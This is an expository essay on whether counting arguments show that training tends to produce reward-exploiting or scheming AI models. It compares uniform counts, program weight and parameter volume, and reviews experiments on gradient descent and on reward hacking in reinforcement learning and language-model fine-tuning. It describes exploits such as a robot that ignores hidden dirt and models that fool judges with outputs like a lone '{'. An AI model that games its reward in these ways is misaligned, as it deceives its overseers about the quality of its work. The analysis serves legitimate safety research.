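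Belrose disagreed with Hubinger's diagnosis. She thought the problem was indifference reasoning of any kind, and that counting functions was just one instance. She accepted that one can weigh networks by the distribution engineers actually use to initialise them, but she wouldn't call this a counting argument, because it relies on a known distribution rather than on indifference. Using ordinary volume would still rely on indifference, because it treats equal regions of parameter space as equally likely. She granted that the disagreement might be about words.

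One objector also questioned program weight, arguing that giving short programs exponentially more weight than long ones is a substantive assumption about what is likely, not indifference. Hubinger replied that the usual derivation starts from indifference, since each bit of the program is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows. Both descriptions are accurate. In the robot's four-token language, all four tokens are equally likely at every position, so "d" has about four times the weight of "d and c". As with Bertrand's chords, a measure can be even over one description of the possibilities and very uneven over another, so calling it uniform doesn't justify it.

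Belrose's version permits the firmest inference so far. If engineers draw a threshold unit's weights from a standard Gaussian and keep the first unit that scores high enough, they get an exploit with probability 56.6%. This follows from how they draw the weights and requires no principle of indifference. To say the same about a unit they train by gradient descent, they would need experiments showing that training reaches the four high scorers in proportion to their starting volumes.

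### Whether counting and simplicity are the same thing

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, later replied to a reviewer on the forum LessWrong who had praised the parody and couldn't see what counting added if training favours simple goals anyway. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Byrnes answered that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. The list "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than the single entry "the goal is helpfulness". The unfinished string "the goal is" is also simpler than "the goal is helpfulness", because it is shorter. If a program contains only the unfinished string, the goal will be whatever happens to come after it in memory.

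In the simplest case, the two views give the same number. If naming a goal takes 40 bits, leaving it out frees those 40 bits to take any of 2⁴⁰ settings. It also makes the program 40 bits shorter, which multiplies its weight by 2⁴⁰.

The same reasoning can be applied to a robot whose proxy scores some observations and leaves m others open. One kind of program lists the correct actions on the scored observations and takes the rest from leftover bits. Call the length of its fixed part a. The leftover bits can produce 2ᵐ policies, nearly all of them exploits, with a combined weight of 2⁻ᵃ. Another program applies the intended rule everywhere and has length k, so its weight is 2⁻ᵏ. If these are the only programs that score well, then

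exploit fraction among high scorers ≈ 2⁻ᵃ / (2⁻ᵃ + 2⁻ᵏ)

The exploits' share of the weight no longer depends on the number of open observations. If the intended rule is ten bits shorter than the fixed part of the other program, exploits have about 0.1% of the weight, and if it is ten bits longer, they have about 99.9%. Byrnes's equivalence therefore doesn't bring back the uniform count. The share depends on whether stating the intended rule takes less space than listing the scored cases and leaving the rest to chance. The rule for addition is far shorter than a list of 992 answers, but the rule for a complicated human preference could easily be longer than the list of scored cases if the proxy covers that preference with a few crude checks.

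Carlsmith distinguishes counting from simplicity, because "simple" can just mean "probable". If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" needs less evidence than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Calling the first hypothesis simpler only restates that it covers more people, which Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. If the class of schemers is large, "training selects a schemer" may be simple in this sense even if no individual schemer has a simple algorithm.

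In the wall-colour example, a high-scoring policy is probably an exploit under the uniform count, because 21 of the 22 are exploits. Eighteen of those exploits depend on wall colour and need fairly long programs, so a preference for simple policies would disfavour each of them. Someone who inferred that the exploits are simple because there are many of them would wrongly expect that preference to favour them.

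Byrnes and Carlsmith can both be right, because they describe different counts. Byrnes's equivalence holds for counts of complete programs, including their unused bits, but not for the uniform measure, which counts each function once.

Byrnes also argued that deceiving people takes long-term planning, which random networks can't do, so counting is evidence against a model having that ability. But people debating powerful AI already assume that the model has it, so its rarity no longer counts against scheming. Running time might still count against scheming, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, though Byrnes thought this evidence could be negligible. He also accepted that counting arguments provide almost no evidence about scheming if a model isn't capable of it.

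An exploit fraction can be a share of all policies or a share of high scorers. Suppose every policy that scores well needs the same 50-bit program for recognising dirt. This divides the weight of the exploits among all policies by 2⁵⁰ but leaves their share of the high scorers unchanged. If only the exploits need an extra component, such as a way to tell when the camera is on, the bits needed to specify it reduce their share of the high scorers as well.

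### Conclusions that hold under every measure

In the exchange that followed, another commenter defended counting in a different way. This commenter granted that counting always requires some measure, but argued that nobody has to single out one as correct, because AI systems end up caring about something other than human values under all well-defined measures that seem reasonable.

The commenter agreed that some measure is always necessary but said the argument doesn't depend on which one, because AI systems end up caring about something other than human values under every well-defined measure that seems reasonable. The reviewer replied with the example of a game-playing policy that learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, even though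 astronomically many bizarre policies would also have fitted those episodes.

Appealing to every reasonable measure is a valid form of argument, and it can be tested in a small environment. In the robot example, exploits make up at least half of the high scorers under any measure that gives "c" at least as much weight as "d". All three measures do this in their basic versions, so "at least half" might seem to hold without privileging any one measure.

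It fails if the two sensors differ in strength. For example, if one input of the threshold unit with standard Gaussian parameters switches between 0 and 0.1 instead of 0 and 1, the solid angles of the cones change as follows.

| Dirt signal | Camera signal | d | c | d and c | Exploits among high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.79% | 4.79% | 1.46% | 56.6% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 11.2% | 0.08% | 0.50% | 4.9% |
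| 0.1 | 1 | 0.08% | 11.2% | 0.50% | 99.3% |

A weak camera signal rarely changes what a random unit does, so policies that depend on the camera lose nearly all their weight. A weak dirt signal has the same effect on the intended policy. All three rows describe units that an engineer might build, and the robot has the same sixteen policies and the same rewards in each. The claim that exploits make up at least half of the high scorers depends on treating the dirt and camera signals alike, so it doesn't hold for every reasonable measure.

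The commenter's claim about human values might still hold under a much wider range of measures, but someone who makes such a claim should say which measures it covers and check them. With an enumeration, one can do this by calculating the fraction under each measure and reporting the range.

A LessWrong post of 22 May 2026 used Bertrand's chords to reopen the dispute. It argues that the apparent share of dangerous goals depends on how one reduces a complicated system to a space of goals, much as the Mercator projection makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The post recommends arguing about the process that generates AI systems, since "random" has no meaning until somebody describes the sampling.

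A commenter answered that this only moved the problem to the choice of space. One could spread one's uncertainty over many spaces, the commenter argued, and in almost all of them, minds that value human happiness do not take up a large share. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objections as the original.

Suppose we draw a measure over the robot's four high-scoring policies at random, with every way of dividing the total weight among them equally likely. Exploits have more than half the weight in 7/8 of the draws. This is weaker support for the commenter than it sounds, because drawing measures this way still treats the four policies alike, and the exploits' average share is 3/4, the same as under the uniform count. A different way of drawing the measures could have favoured the intended policy, so the claim that almost all measures agree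 needs as much justification as the original count did.

The commenter made the argument more concrete by considering every possible setting of the weights in an enormous network of the kind behind current language models. Some fraction of the settings would be superintelligent, and only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly, so making friendly systems likely would require building a lot of very specific information into the distribution. The author found this a more reasonable starting point, but replied with an example from biology. Only a vanishing fraction of the DNA that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it wasn't hard for a selection process to arise under which legs are common. We don't know how hard it would be to arrange the same for friendliness.

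Another commenter objected that the post's reasoning would count against assigning probabilities to anything new. The author replied that they were arguing only against taking starting probabilities from a uniform distribution over a convenient space. They eventually conceded that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further the arguments are from how people actually train these systems. For a robot that runs on a neural network, a fraction calculated from the network's initialisation would therefore be better evidence than a uniform count of its policies. That fraction would still be a starting estimate, which any evidence about training could override.

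Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, takes a stronger position and sides with Belrose and Pope. Gyges compares counting arguments about AI with the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. Evolution modifies existing proteins rather than assembling them from scratch. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% alike, so small changes can fairly easily turn one into the other. The size of the space hardly matters if a search can climb through it in small steps, and Gyges argues that AI developers also start from what they already have. On this view, we should ask which systems a search can reach from there, which a count of possible minds doesn't show.

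Gyges is right that the path a search takes matters more than the size of the space, but the path can favour exploits too. Suppose a program starts from any of the robot's sixteen policies and changes one action at a time, keeping each change that raises the proxy return. It will learn to clean up visible dirt, because this avoids a larger penalty than it incurs, and to stop cleaning on the other three observations, because there cleaning only incurs the penalty e. It ends at "d and c" from every starting policy.

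## Which measure best predicts what gradient descent finds?

The search at the end of the last section changed one action at a time and always ended at "d and c". Gradient descent makes small changes to a network's weights instead, so it needs a policy that can change gradually. Replacing the unit's threshold with a sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), gives the robot such a policy. It now cleans with probability

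σ(w₁·d + w₂·c + b)

With all three parameters at zero, it cleans half the time whatever it observes.

Write p₁₁ for the probability of cleaning when d and c are both 1, p₁₀ for the probability when only d is 1, and so on. The expected proxy return is

J = −(1 − p₁₁) − e(p₁₁ + p₁₀ + p₀₁ + p₀₀)

Raising p₁₁ increases J at a rate of 1 − e, while raising any of the other three lowers it at a rate of e. The weight w₁ affects both dirty observations, so at zero weights J rises with w₁ in proportion to (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e. The same is true of w₂, which affects both observations with the camera on. The term b affects all four observations, so J rises with b in proportion to 1 − 4e. Since e is below 1/4, the first training step raises all three parameters, and the robot becomes more likely to clean than not on every observation. Taking the likelier action each time gives the deterministic policy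 "always clean". Its proxy return is −4e, which is too low for it to count as a high scorer.

Once the robot cleans up visible dirt almost every time, it has little more reward to gain there, and the penalty for unnecessary cleaning outweighs that gain. With e set to 0.1 and a step size of 1, b falls below zero after nearly 50 steps, and the robot stops scrubbing clean floors off camera. Before step 200 it also stops cleaning up hidden dirt and scrubbing clean floors on camera, which leaves the policy "d and c". The intended policy, "d", never appears along the way. It needs w₁ to be larger than w₂, but the two stay equal because the proxy treats d and c alike.

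Small random starting weights break the tie, so the totals for hidden dirt and for a clean floor on camera fall below zero at different times. Between those times, the robot follows "d" in half of the runs and "c" in the other half. If the steps are small enough not to skip a stage, an engineer who stops each run as soon as the robot scores highly will get an exploit 50% of the time. If the engineer keeps training instead, every run will end in an exploit.

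Measured by parameter volume, exploits make up 56.6% of high scorers, and no single figure could match both engineers' results. Raising the threshold to the best possible proxy return would match the second engineer's result, because only "d and c" reaches that return. But a fixed measure doesn't depend on the number of training steps, so we can't use it to decide when to raise the threshold.

### What the volume hypothesis claims

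Volume could still be a good approximation for larger networks. The volume hypothesis holds that training finds solutions that generalise well mainly because such solutions fill more of the low-loss weight space. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several versions. In the strong or Bayesian version, the probability density of ending training at a particular set of weights θ is proportional to

ρ(θ) · exp(−L(θ))

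where ρ is the density of the starting distribution and L is the training loss, which measures how badly the network fits its training data. If two policies fit equally well, training should then produce them in proportion to their volumes. The architecture would supply all of the preference for simple functions, and the optimiser would only have to lower the loss without playing favourites.

Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks. One training method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, samples weights this way in principle, but it would have to run for an unrealistically long time. Ordinary SGD would also have to run too long, and it doesn't spread its final weights as the formula requires inside a low-loss region that is steeper in some directions than in others.

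In their weaker version, the total chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to the weight that the starting distribution gives to the neighbourhood containing it. This version applies only between regions, so where training stops inside a region doesn't matter. The neighbourhood is the area where the network already behaves well. If it were instead every starting point from which gradient descent leads to the region, the hypothesis would be trivially true by definition.

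The weaker version would be enough for exploits if the intended policy and the exploits lay in separate regions, but the robot's cones for "d" and "d and c" share a face. Training crosses that face from one cone to the other, so a rule about separate regions can't predict how training divides its results between them.

The choice of optimiser could matter too. Adam and similar algorithms adjust the step size for each parameter. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this partly undoes the unevenness of the map from weights to functions, so simple functions lose some of the advantage they get from occupying more volume. That would explain why networks trained with these algorithms often generalise worse than those trained with SGD.

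### A million trained networks

In the most direct comparison, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained the same network a million times from different random starting weights and recorded how often training produced each function. The task was to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network labelled them all correctly. Two networks counted as the same function if they labelled 100 test images identically, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions.

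To measure volume, they estimated the probability that a random network computes each function, given that it fits the training images. They did this by drawing a million samples from a Gaussian process, the infinitely wide approximation described earlier. The SGD runs and the samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the runs and 99.96% of the samples. A few dozen functions made up 90% of the total in each case, and the two probabilities for a given function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the samples.

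Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements, and for other optimisers, including Adam. The uniform count, by contrast, gives every function the same probability, about 10⁻³⁰. The results also support the earlier objection to using that count as a prediction. Over half of all the functions that fit the training images get between 47 and 53 of the test images wrong, while the trained networks averaged fewer than two mistakes.

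The evidence is weaker for exploits. A million runs reveal only the common functions, and Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that SGD finds high-error functions as rarely as their volume predicts. The functions that did appear mostly differed in a few isolated errors, and misreading one image was roughly independent of misreading another. An exploit's errors aren't independent, because the robot that ignores hidden dirt does so every time for the same reason.

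They also tried an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. About a third of the ordinary SGD runs found functions that this version never produced, although its average error was almost the same as for sampling by volume. So two procedures can have similar average accuracy and still differ considerably in which functions they find.

### Guess and check

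Chiang and colleagues, who named the volume hypothesis in 2022, tested it without the infinite-width approximation. They drew random weights until a network fitted all the training examples, a method they called guess and check. This is the blind search from earlier sections, so its results follow parameter volume exactly. They reported that the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD.

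Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that result to a poor choice of starting weights. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

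Large starting weights handicap SGD because they produce large outputs. By the time such a network gets every training example right, its predictions are already very confident, so its loss is close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes. Training in effect stops at the first network that fits. Guess and check isn't sensitive to the size of the weights, because multiplying a whole layer of a ReLU network by a positive number doesn't change its classifications.

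Peleg and Hein then started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already made no training errors, yet further training almost always raised their accuracy on new images. The loss kept rewarding larger margins between the two digits, and larger margins helped on new images. The robot's behavior also depended on when training stopped, but its extra steps led to the exploit because the proxy kept rewarding less cleaning.

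This experiment can't be repeated with much more data, because a function that labels images at random fits n examples from two classes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images.

### Width and depth

They also varied the network's width and depth. SGD improved as the layers got wider, while guess and check mostly stayed the same, so they credit the improvement to SGD. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and SGD either got worse too or didn't change. They attribute the effect of depth in these experiments to the architecture, but don't claim that depth is harmful in general.

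*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results about both for a simpler problem. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The learner writes its guess as a product of several matrices, which act like the layers of a network. It is then tested on predicting measurements in directions that the training measurements don't cover at all.

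Their first theorem shows that guess and check fails as the layers get wider. The chance that a matrix generalises, given that it fits the measurements, approaches the chance that a random matrix chosen without any measurements would generalise. When the starting weights are Gaussian, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. As the layers widen, the entries of the product approach independent Gaussian numbers, so in the limit, fitting some measurements gives no information about the others, and parameter volume has the same defect as the uniform count. By contrast, an earlier theorem, which they restate, shows that gradient descent generalises at any width in a two-layer version of the problem, with high probability, if the starting weights are small enough.

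The second theorem shows that the probability that guess and check fails to generalise falls at least as fast as 1/d as the number of layers d grows. A product of many random matrices is close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The theorem assumes that the unknown matrix also has rank one, so depth helps because the architecture happens to be biased towards the right answer. The guarantee wouldn't cover a designer whose intended policy didn't match that bias.

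The inputs probably explain why wide networks fail here when the infinitely wide approximation did so well on digits. Each column of the matrix is the network's output for a separate input, and these inputs have nothing in common. Two pictures of a 7 share many pixels, so even an infinitely wide random network tends to give them similar outputs. Parameter volume may therefore still be a good predictor for images when networks are wide, though the theorem shows that it can't be reliable for every task. The theorem's conditions are also narrow, since the width result requires an activation function that is symmetric about zero, which excludes ReLU, and the depth result requires layers with no activation function.

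### More training data

The studies so far used either very few images or thousands. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, covered the range between with a method from physics. They restricted every weight to −1 or +1, so a network with N weights has 2ᴺ possible settings. Their base model had 75,958 weights. They wanted to know how many settings, g(A, Q), achieve both a training score of A and a test score of Q, for each A and Q.

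Guess and check would almost never find a setting with a perfect training score. The Wang–Landau algorithm makes rare scores easier to reach by keeping a running estimate of g and steering away from scores that it has found to be common:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and work out the new scores A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if that ratio is above 1.
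3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current scores by a factor f, which makes the search less likely to return to them.
4. Once the search has visited all the scores about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue, until f is almost exactly 1.

If the estimates were exact, the search would visit every pair of scores equally often, so roughly even visits suggest that the estimates are good. Pakman and colleagues ran several searches on overlapping ranges of scores and joined the results. The longest calculation took 645 hours. They then used the estimates to find the most common test accuracy among networks with a perfect training score. This is very nearly the accuracy that guess and check would achieve if anyone could run it for long enough.

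The table compares accuracy on new MNIST images across the three studies. Pakman and colleagues used all ten digits, so guessing would score 10% in their rows and 50% in the others.

| Study | Training images | Sampled by volume | Gradient-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein (0 or 7) | 16 | 82.8% | 96.3% |
| Pakman and colleagues (ten digits) | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| Pakman and colleagues (ten digits) | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
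| Pakman and colleagues (ten digits) | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Mingard and colleagues (odd or even) | 10,000 | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the amount of data grows, which would reconcile the earlier studies. For their base model, the advantage fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. They repeated the comparison with a deeper network, a wider network and pictures of clothing. The advantage shrank at every increase in data but one with full gradient descent, while with SGD it grew slightly in three of twelve cases.

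Measuring the gap in percentage points can exaggerate the convergence, however, because any gap has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. With 30 digits, the base model made 1.7 times as many errors when sampled by volume as when trained by gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on digits, but fell for all three on clothing. So the methods converge on clothing, but it is less clear that they converge on digits.

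Pakman and colleagues summarise an argument, from earlier work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues, that gives a good theoretical reason to expect some convergence. Suppose the correct function has weight p, so that guess and check would try about 1/p functions before finding it. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. About ln(1/p)/ε examples are therefore enough to eliminate nearly all the functions that are wrong that often. For p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε = 5%, that is about 1,400 examples. With enough data, any method that fits the examples and isn't strongly biased towards bad functions will find a good one.

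This argument doesn't carry over to exploits. More examples eliminate a function only if they can reveal its mistakes, and the cleaning robot could train for a million episodes without the proxy ever penalising it for hidden dirt. Volume and training agree best when the data have already excluded most alternatives, but with a flawed proxy the exploits remain.

Gradient descent did worse in other measurements. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used molecular simulation algorithms to map how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance, and called the logarithm of that volume entropy. The journal version (2026) reports that, across four tasks, high-entropy networks generally did better on new data than networks trained by conventional methods such as SGD. The advantage was greater in narrow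 networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one example it vanished when the network was wide enough. If typical low-loss networks generalise better than trained ones, then well-generalising solutions fill much of the low-loss space, as the volume hypothesis says, but SGD can't be sampling that space in proportion to volume.

### Networks that generalise late

Sometimes a network fits its training data early but generalises only after much more training, a delay called grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to a liquid that cools into glass before its molecules can settle into a crystal. On this account, gradient descent lowers the loss so fast that the network gets stuck among solutions that fit the data without generalising, even though those that generalise occupy more parameter volume. The advantage of high-entropy solutions was greater in this paper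 than in the earlier work. When a network groks, parameter volume predicts the right kind of solution only if training continues until the delay ends.

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes a related experiment, the newest comparison for networks with attention layers, which define the transformers used in today's language models. The experiment used networks that had generalised perfectly on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Some were sampled by volume and others were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Both kinds were then trained to memorise new, noisy data. The networks sampled by volume kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75%.

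Before the noise, the two kinds of network would have performed the same on any arithmetic test. Volume had correctly predicted what the trained networks computed, but not their location in weight space, which affected what they learned next. An exploit fraction describes only the policy at one moment. Two robots could both follow the intended policy and still differ in how easily further training would lead them to exploit the reward.

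Volume may still be a useful measure for transformers. This test used only toy arithmetic and didn't compare how often training and random sampling reach each function, a comparison that Mingard and colleagues made for simpler networks.

### A short program that training can't find

Program weight is harder to test, since nobody can list all the programs for a function on images. It would often agree with parameter volume, because both favour simple functions. But parity, the odd-or-even rule used earlier to distinguish program length from circuit size, has a short program and is still hard for gradient descent to learn.

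Suppose a robot has 30 binary sensors and should clean when an odd number of the sensors in a certain subset are on. A program for this rule needs 30 bits to specify the subset, plus a short loop, for which we can allow 300 bits. The proxy checks the robot's action on 1,000 random readings out of the 2³⁰ possible. A program that stores the answers to those checks needs about 1,000 bits, because the answers look like coin flips. The intended program is therefore about 670 bits shorter, so under program weight the exploit fraction among high scorers is practically zero.

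Gradient descent has almost nothing to follow towards that program. Write the correct answer as y, which is +1 for "clean" and −1 for "do nothing", and the network's output as h. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for any one weight is the average of

2(h − y) · h′

where h′ is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the product y·h′ depends on which sensors count, so the useful signal is the correlation between y and h′.

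There are 2³⁰ possible subsets. The parities of any two different subsets are uncorrelated over all sensor readings, so they act like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of their correlations with h′ add up to the mean square of h′. If the designers picked the subset at random, its expected share of that total is 2⁻³⁰, so the signal is typically about 2⁻¹⁵, or 1/32,768, of the size of h′. Averaging over 1,000 readings leaves random noise of about 1/32 of the size of h′, which is about a thousand times the signal. Shrinking the noise to the size of the signal would take about a billion readings.

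A large network can still fit the 1,000 checks by memorising them, and it would then be right on about half of the other readings. So training would produce an exploit nearly every time, even though program weight predicts almost none. The difficulty depends on the number of sensors. The robot's policy "d equals c" is also a parity question, but with two bits the factor is 1/2 rather than 1/32,768.

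Parameter volume probably does better on parity. Mingard and colleagues measured a function's complexity by the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label, and found that functions with a high share tended to have little volume. Changing any one of the relevant sensors flips a parity, so every reading has such a neighbour. This suggests that a random network would rarely compute a parity of many sensors, just as a trained network would rarely learn one. Nobody in these studies measured this directly.

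### How far to trust parameter volume

Of the three measures, parameter volume best predicts what gradient descent finds, because it at least describes the weight space through which training moves. The uniform count is wrong about every trained network in these experiments. Program weight is generally right to favor short programs, but it doesn't account for whether a gradient leads to them.

Volume is the best predictor of the three, but it isn't accurate enough to give an exploit fraction. Mingard and colleagues found that the two probabilities of a function usually agreed within a factor of ten, which is close on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude. For the robot, an error of that size in the ratio of exploits to the intended policy would turn 56.6% into anything from about 12% to 93%. Volume is more informative when it strongly favours one side. If the intended policy had 10²⁰ times the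 volume of all the exploits together, a factor of ten would hardly matter.

Even that assumes that results from digit recognition apply to exploits. All of these experiments concern supervised learning, mostly classification with small networks, and none counts exploits. They test a network on new cases whose correct answers follow the same rule as the training data, but that may not hold when the network is trained on a proxy with a loophole.

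An engineer can't correct for this by shifting the volume estimate in a cautious direction either, because the error can go both ways. Gradient descent found better solutions than volume predicted in the experiments of Peleg and Hein and of Pakman and colleagues, but worse ones in those of Yang and colleagues. For the robot, gradient descent produced fewer exploits than volume predicted if training stopped at the first high scorer, and more if training continued.

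## Does the answer hold for reinforcement learning and fine-tuned language models?

The experiments in the last section gave networks a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, because only the outputs it samples receive rewards. If it never produces an exploiting output, no reward can reinforce one. The robot in the last section avoided this problem only because we calculated its gradient exactly, taking every action into account, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples.

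Language models also don't begin reinforcement learning with random weights. Developers first train them to predict text and follow instructions, so the starting policy can already do many tasks. Parameter volume and random weight guessing both use the distribution of weights at random initialisation, long before reinforcement learning begins.

Both differences suggest a fourth measure, which weights each behaviour by how often the starting policy produces it. Suppose a language model controls the sixteen-policy robot and, before any reinforcement learning, takes the intended action with probability 95% on each observation. If we draw one action for each observation, we get the intended policy with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. The exploit "d and c" gets a weight of 4.3%, and the other two exploits get about 0.2% each. By weight, exploits make up 4.7% of all policies and 5.5% of high scorers,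 compared with 55.6% or more of high scorers under the basic versions of the other three measures.

Nobody can list all the policies of a language model, so the practical unit is a single output. The exploit fraction is then the share of outputs that exploit the reward.

### How reward changes the starting policy

Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting policy. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting policy produces output y, π(y) for the probability after training, and r(y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

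J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and β sets how much it costs. To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π\*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the divergence from π\*, which is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore π\*, the starting policy with each output reweighted by exp(r/β).

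Suppose that 0.1% of starting outputs are exploits with reward 1 and the rest have reward 0.5. Reweighting multiplies the odds of an exploit by exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is 148, and exploits grow to 12.9% of outputs. At β = 0.05 it is about 22,000, and they grow to 95.7%. The table also covers two other values of β and a much rarer exploit.

| β | Exploits start at 0.1% | Exploits start at one in a million |
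|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.025 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Predicting the outcome therefore requires both the starting fraction and the optimisation pressure. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer only halves the β at which it takes over, because β is in the formula's exponent and the starting odds are not.

The same thing happens to the robot that starts out 95% reliable. Its return and its penalty are both sums over the four observations, so the formula applies to each observation separately. With a cleaning cost of 0.1, the robot leaves hidden dirt 5% of the time at the start, 28% of the time at β = 0.05 and 89% at β = 0.02.

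Training without a penalty also applies a finite amount of pressure. If every step multiplied each output's probability by exp(η·r) and rescaled, t steps would give the same formula with 1/β equal to ηt, so training for longer would act like a smaller β. Some developers keep the penalty but regularly replace π₀ with the current policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that i rounds of this have the same optimum as a single round with a penalty of β/i. In the example, a second round at β = 0.1 would raise exploits from 12.9% to 95.7%. But when Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, no weaker fixed penalty did as well as the resets. The formula gives the best policy for a given penalty, which training doesn't necessarily reach.

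Pressure doesn't change the ratio between outputs with equal rewards. Suppose another 2% of starting outputs are honest solutions that also earn 1. Honest solutions then outnumber exploits twenty to one at any β, so exploits can't exceed 4.8% of outputs. If honest solutions make up only 0.01% of starting outputs, exploits can reach 91%. Each limit is the fraction of high-scoring outputs that are exploits, measured under the starting policy.

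### Exploits that training never samples

The optimum depends on the reward of every output, but training uses only the rewards of the outputs it samples. If 0.1% of outputs are exploits, the chance of sampling at least one in 1,000 independent draws is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For an exploit that makes up one output in a million, the chance is 0.1%, even though the table shows that it makes up 99.8% of outputs at the optimum when β = 0.025.

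Producing an exploit once usually isn't enough for exploitation to take off. The judge experiment in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used a small language model that answered maths problems, and judges that sometimes accepted answers such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Without any tampering, one model produced only five such outputs in 76,800 samples, and exploitation never took off. The experimenters therefore fine-tuned the model beforehand on examples that included 14 such patterns. In the runs where one of these planted patterns took off, the model had already been rewarded for it between 234 and 804 times.

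The research group EleutherAI draws a safety test from this. If a model's expected number of exploits per run is many orders of magnitude below one, the run is very unlikely to produce a model that exploits its reward. Such a low rate is hard to measure. With simple sampling, showing with 95% confidence that a run has less than a 5% chance of meeting an exploit takes about sixty exploit-free samples for every output in the run.

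EleutherAI tried a method that takes less compute on a model with 20 billion parameters. It started the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to exploits, counted how often exploits followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the earliest checkpoint this gave a rate of 3 in a billion, while ordinary sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. The estimate was too low because most of the early exploits came from reasoning that never mentioned exploiting anything, which the starting text didn't cover. The trend in the estimates did predict which exploits would become common, but mainly by separating a model fine-tuned on exploits from models trained on other data. None of this involved reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced exploits less readily than expected, and that Qwen models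 learned them very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for some.

A model can also explore without any change to its weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of games while remembering the earlier ones. Three of the five models found exploits, often only after several games, and a model that had exploited once almost always did so again. Measuring the starting rate on first games alone would have underestimated it.

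### How well starting rates predict exploitation

The simplest evidence comes from a company blog post, Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The experimenters asked a billion-parameter model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. They used a different word in each run and trained for 100 steps of 128 outputs each.

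| Rewarded word | Share of starting stories | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Words that started out more common took over sooner. Prime Intellect estimates that above a starting share of about 1%, each doubling of that share saves three to five steps. If the same rule held below 1%, "Tuesday" would have needed about 30 steps. It needed more than three times as many, probably because the model had to produce the word before training could reinforce it much. "Tuesday" also fits badly into a story about an ancient forest, which may have slowed it down too.

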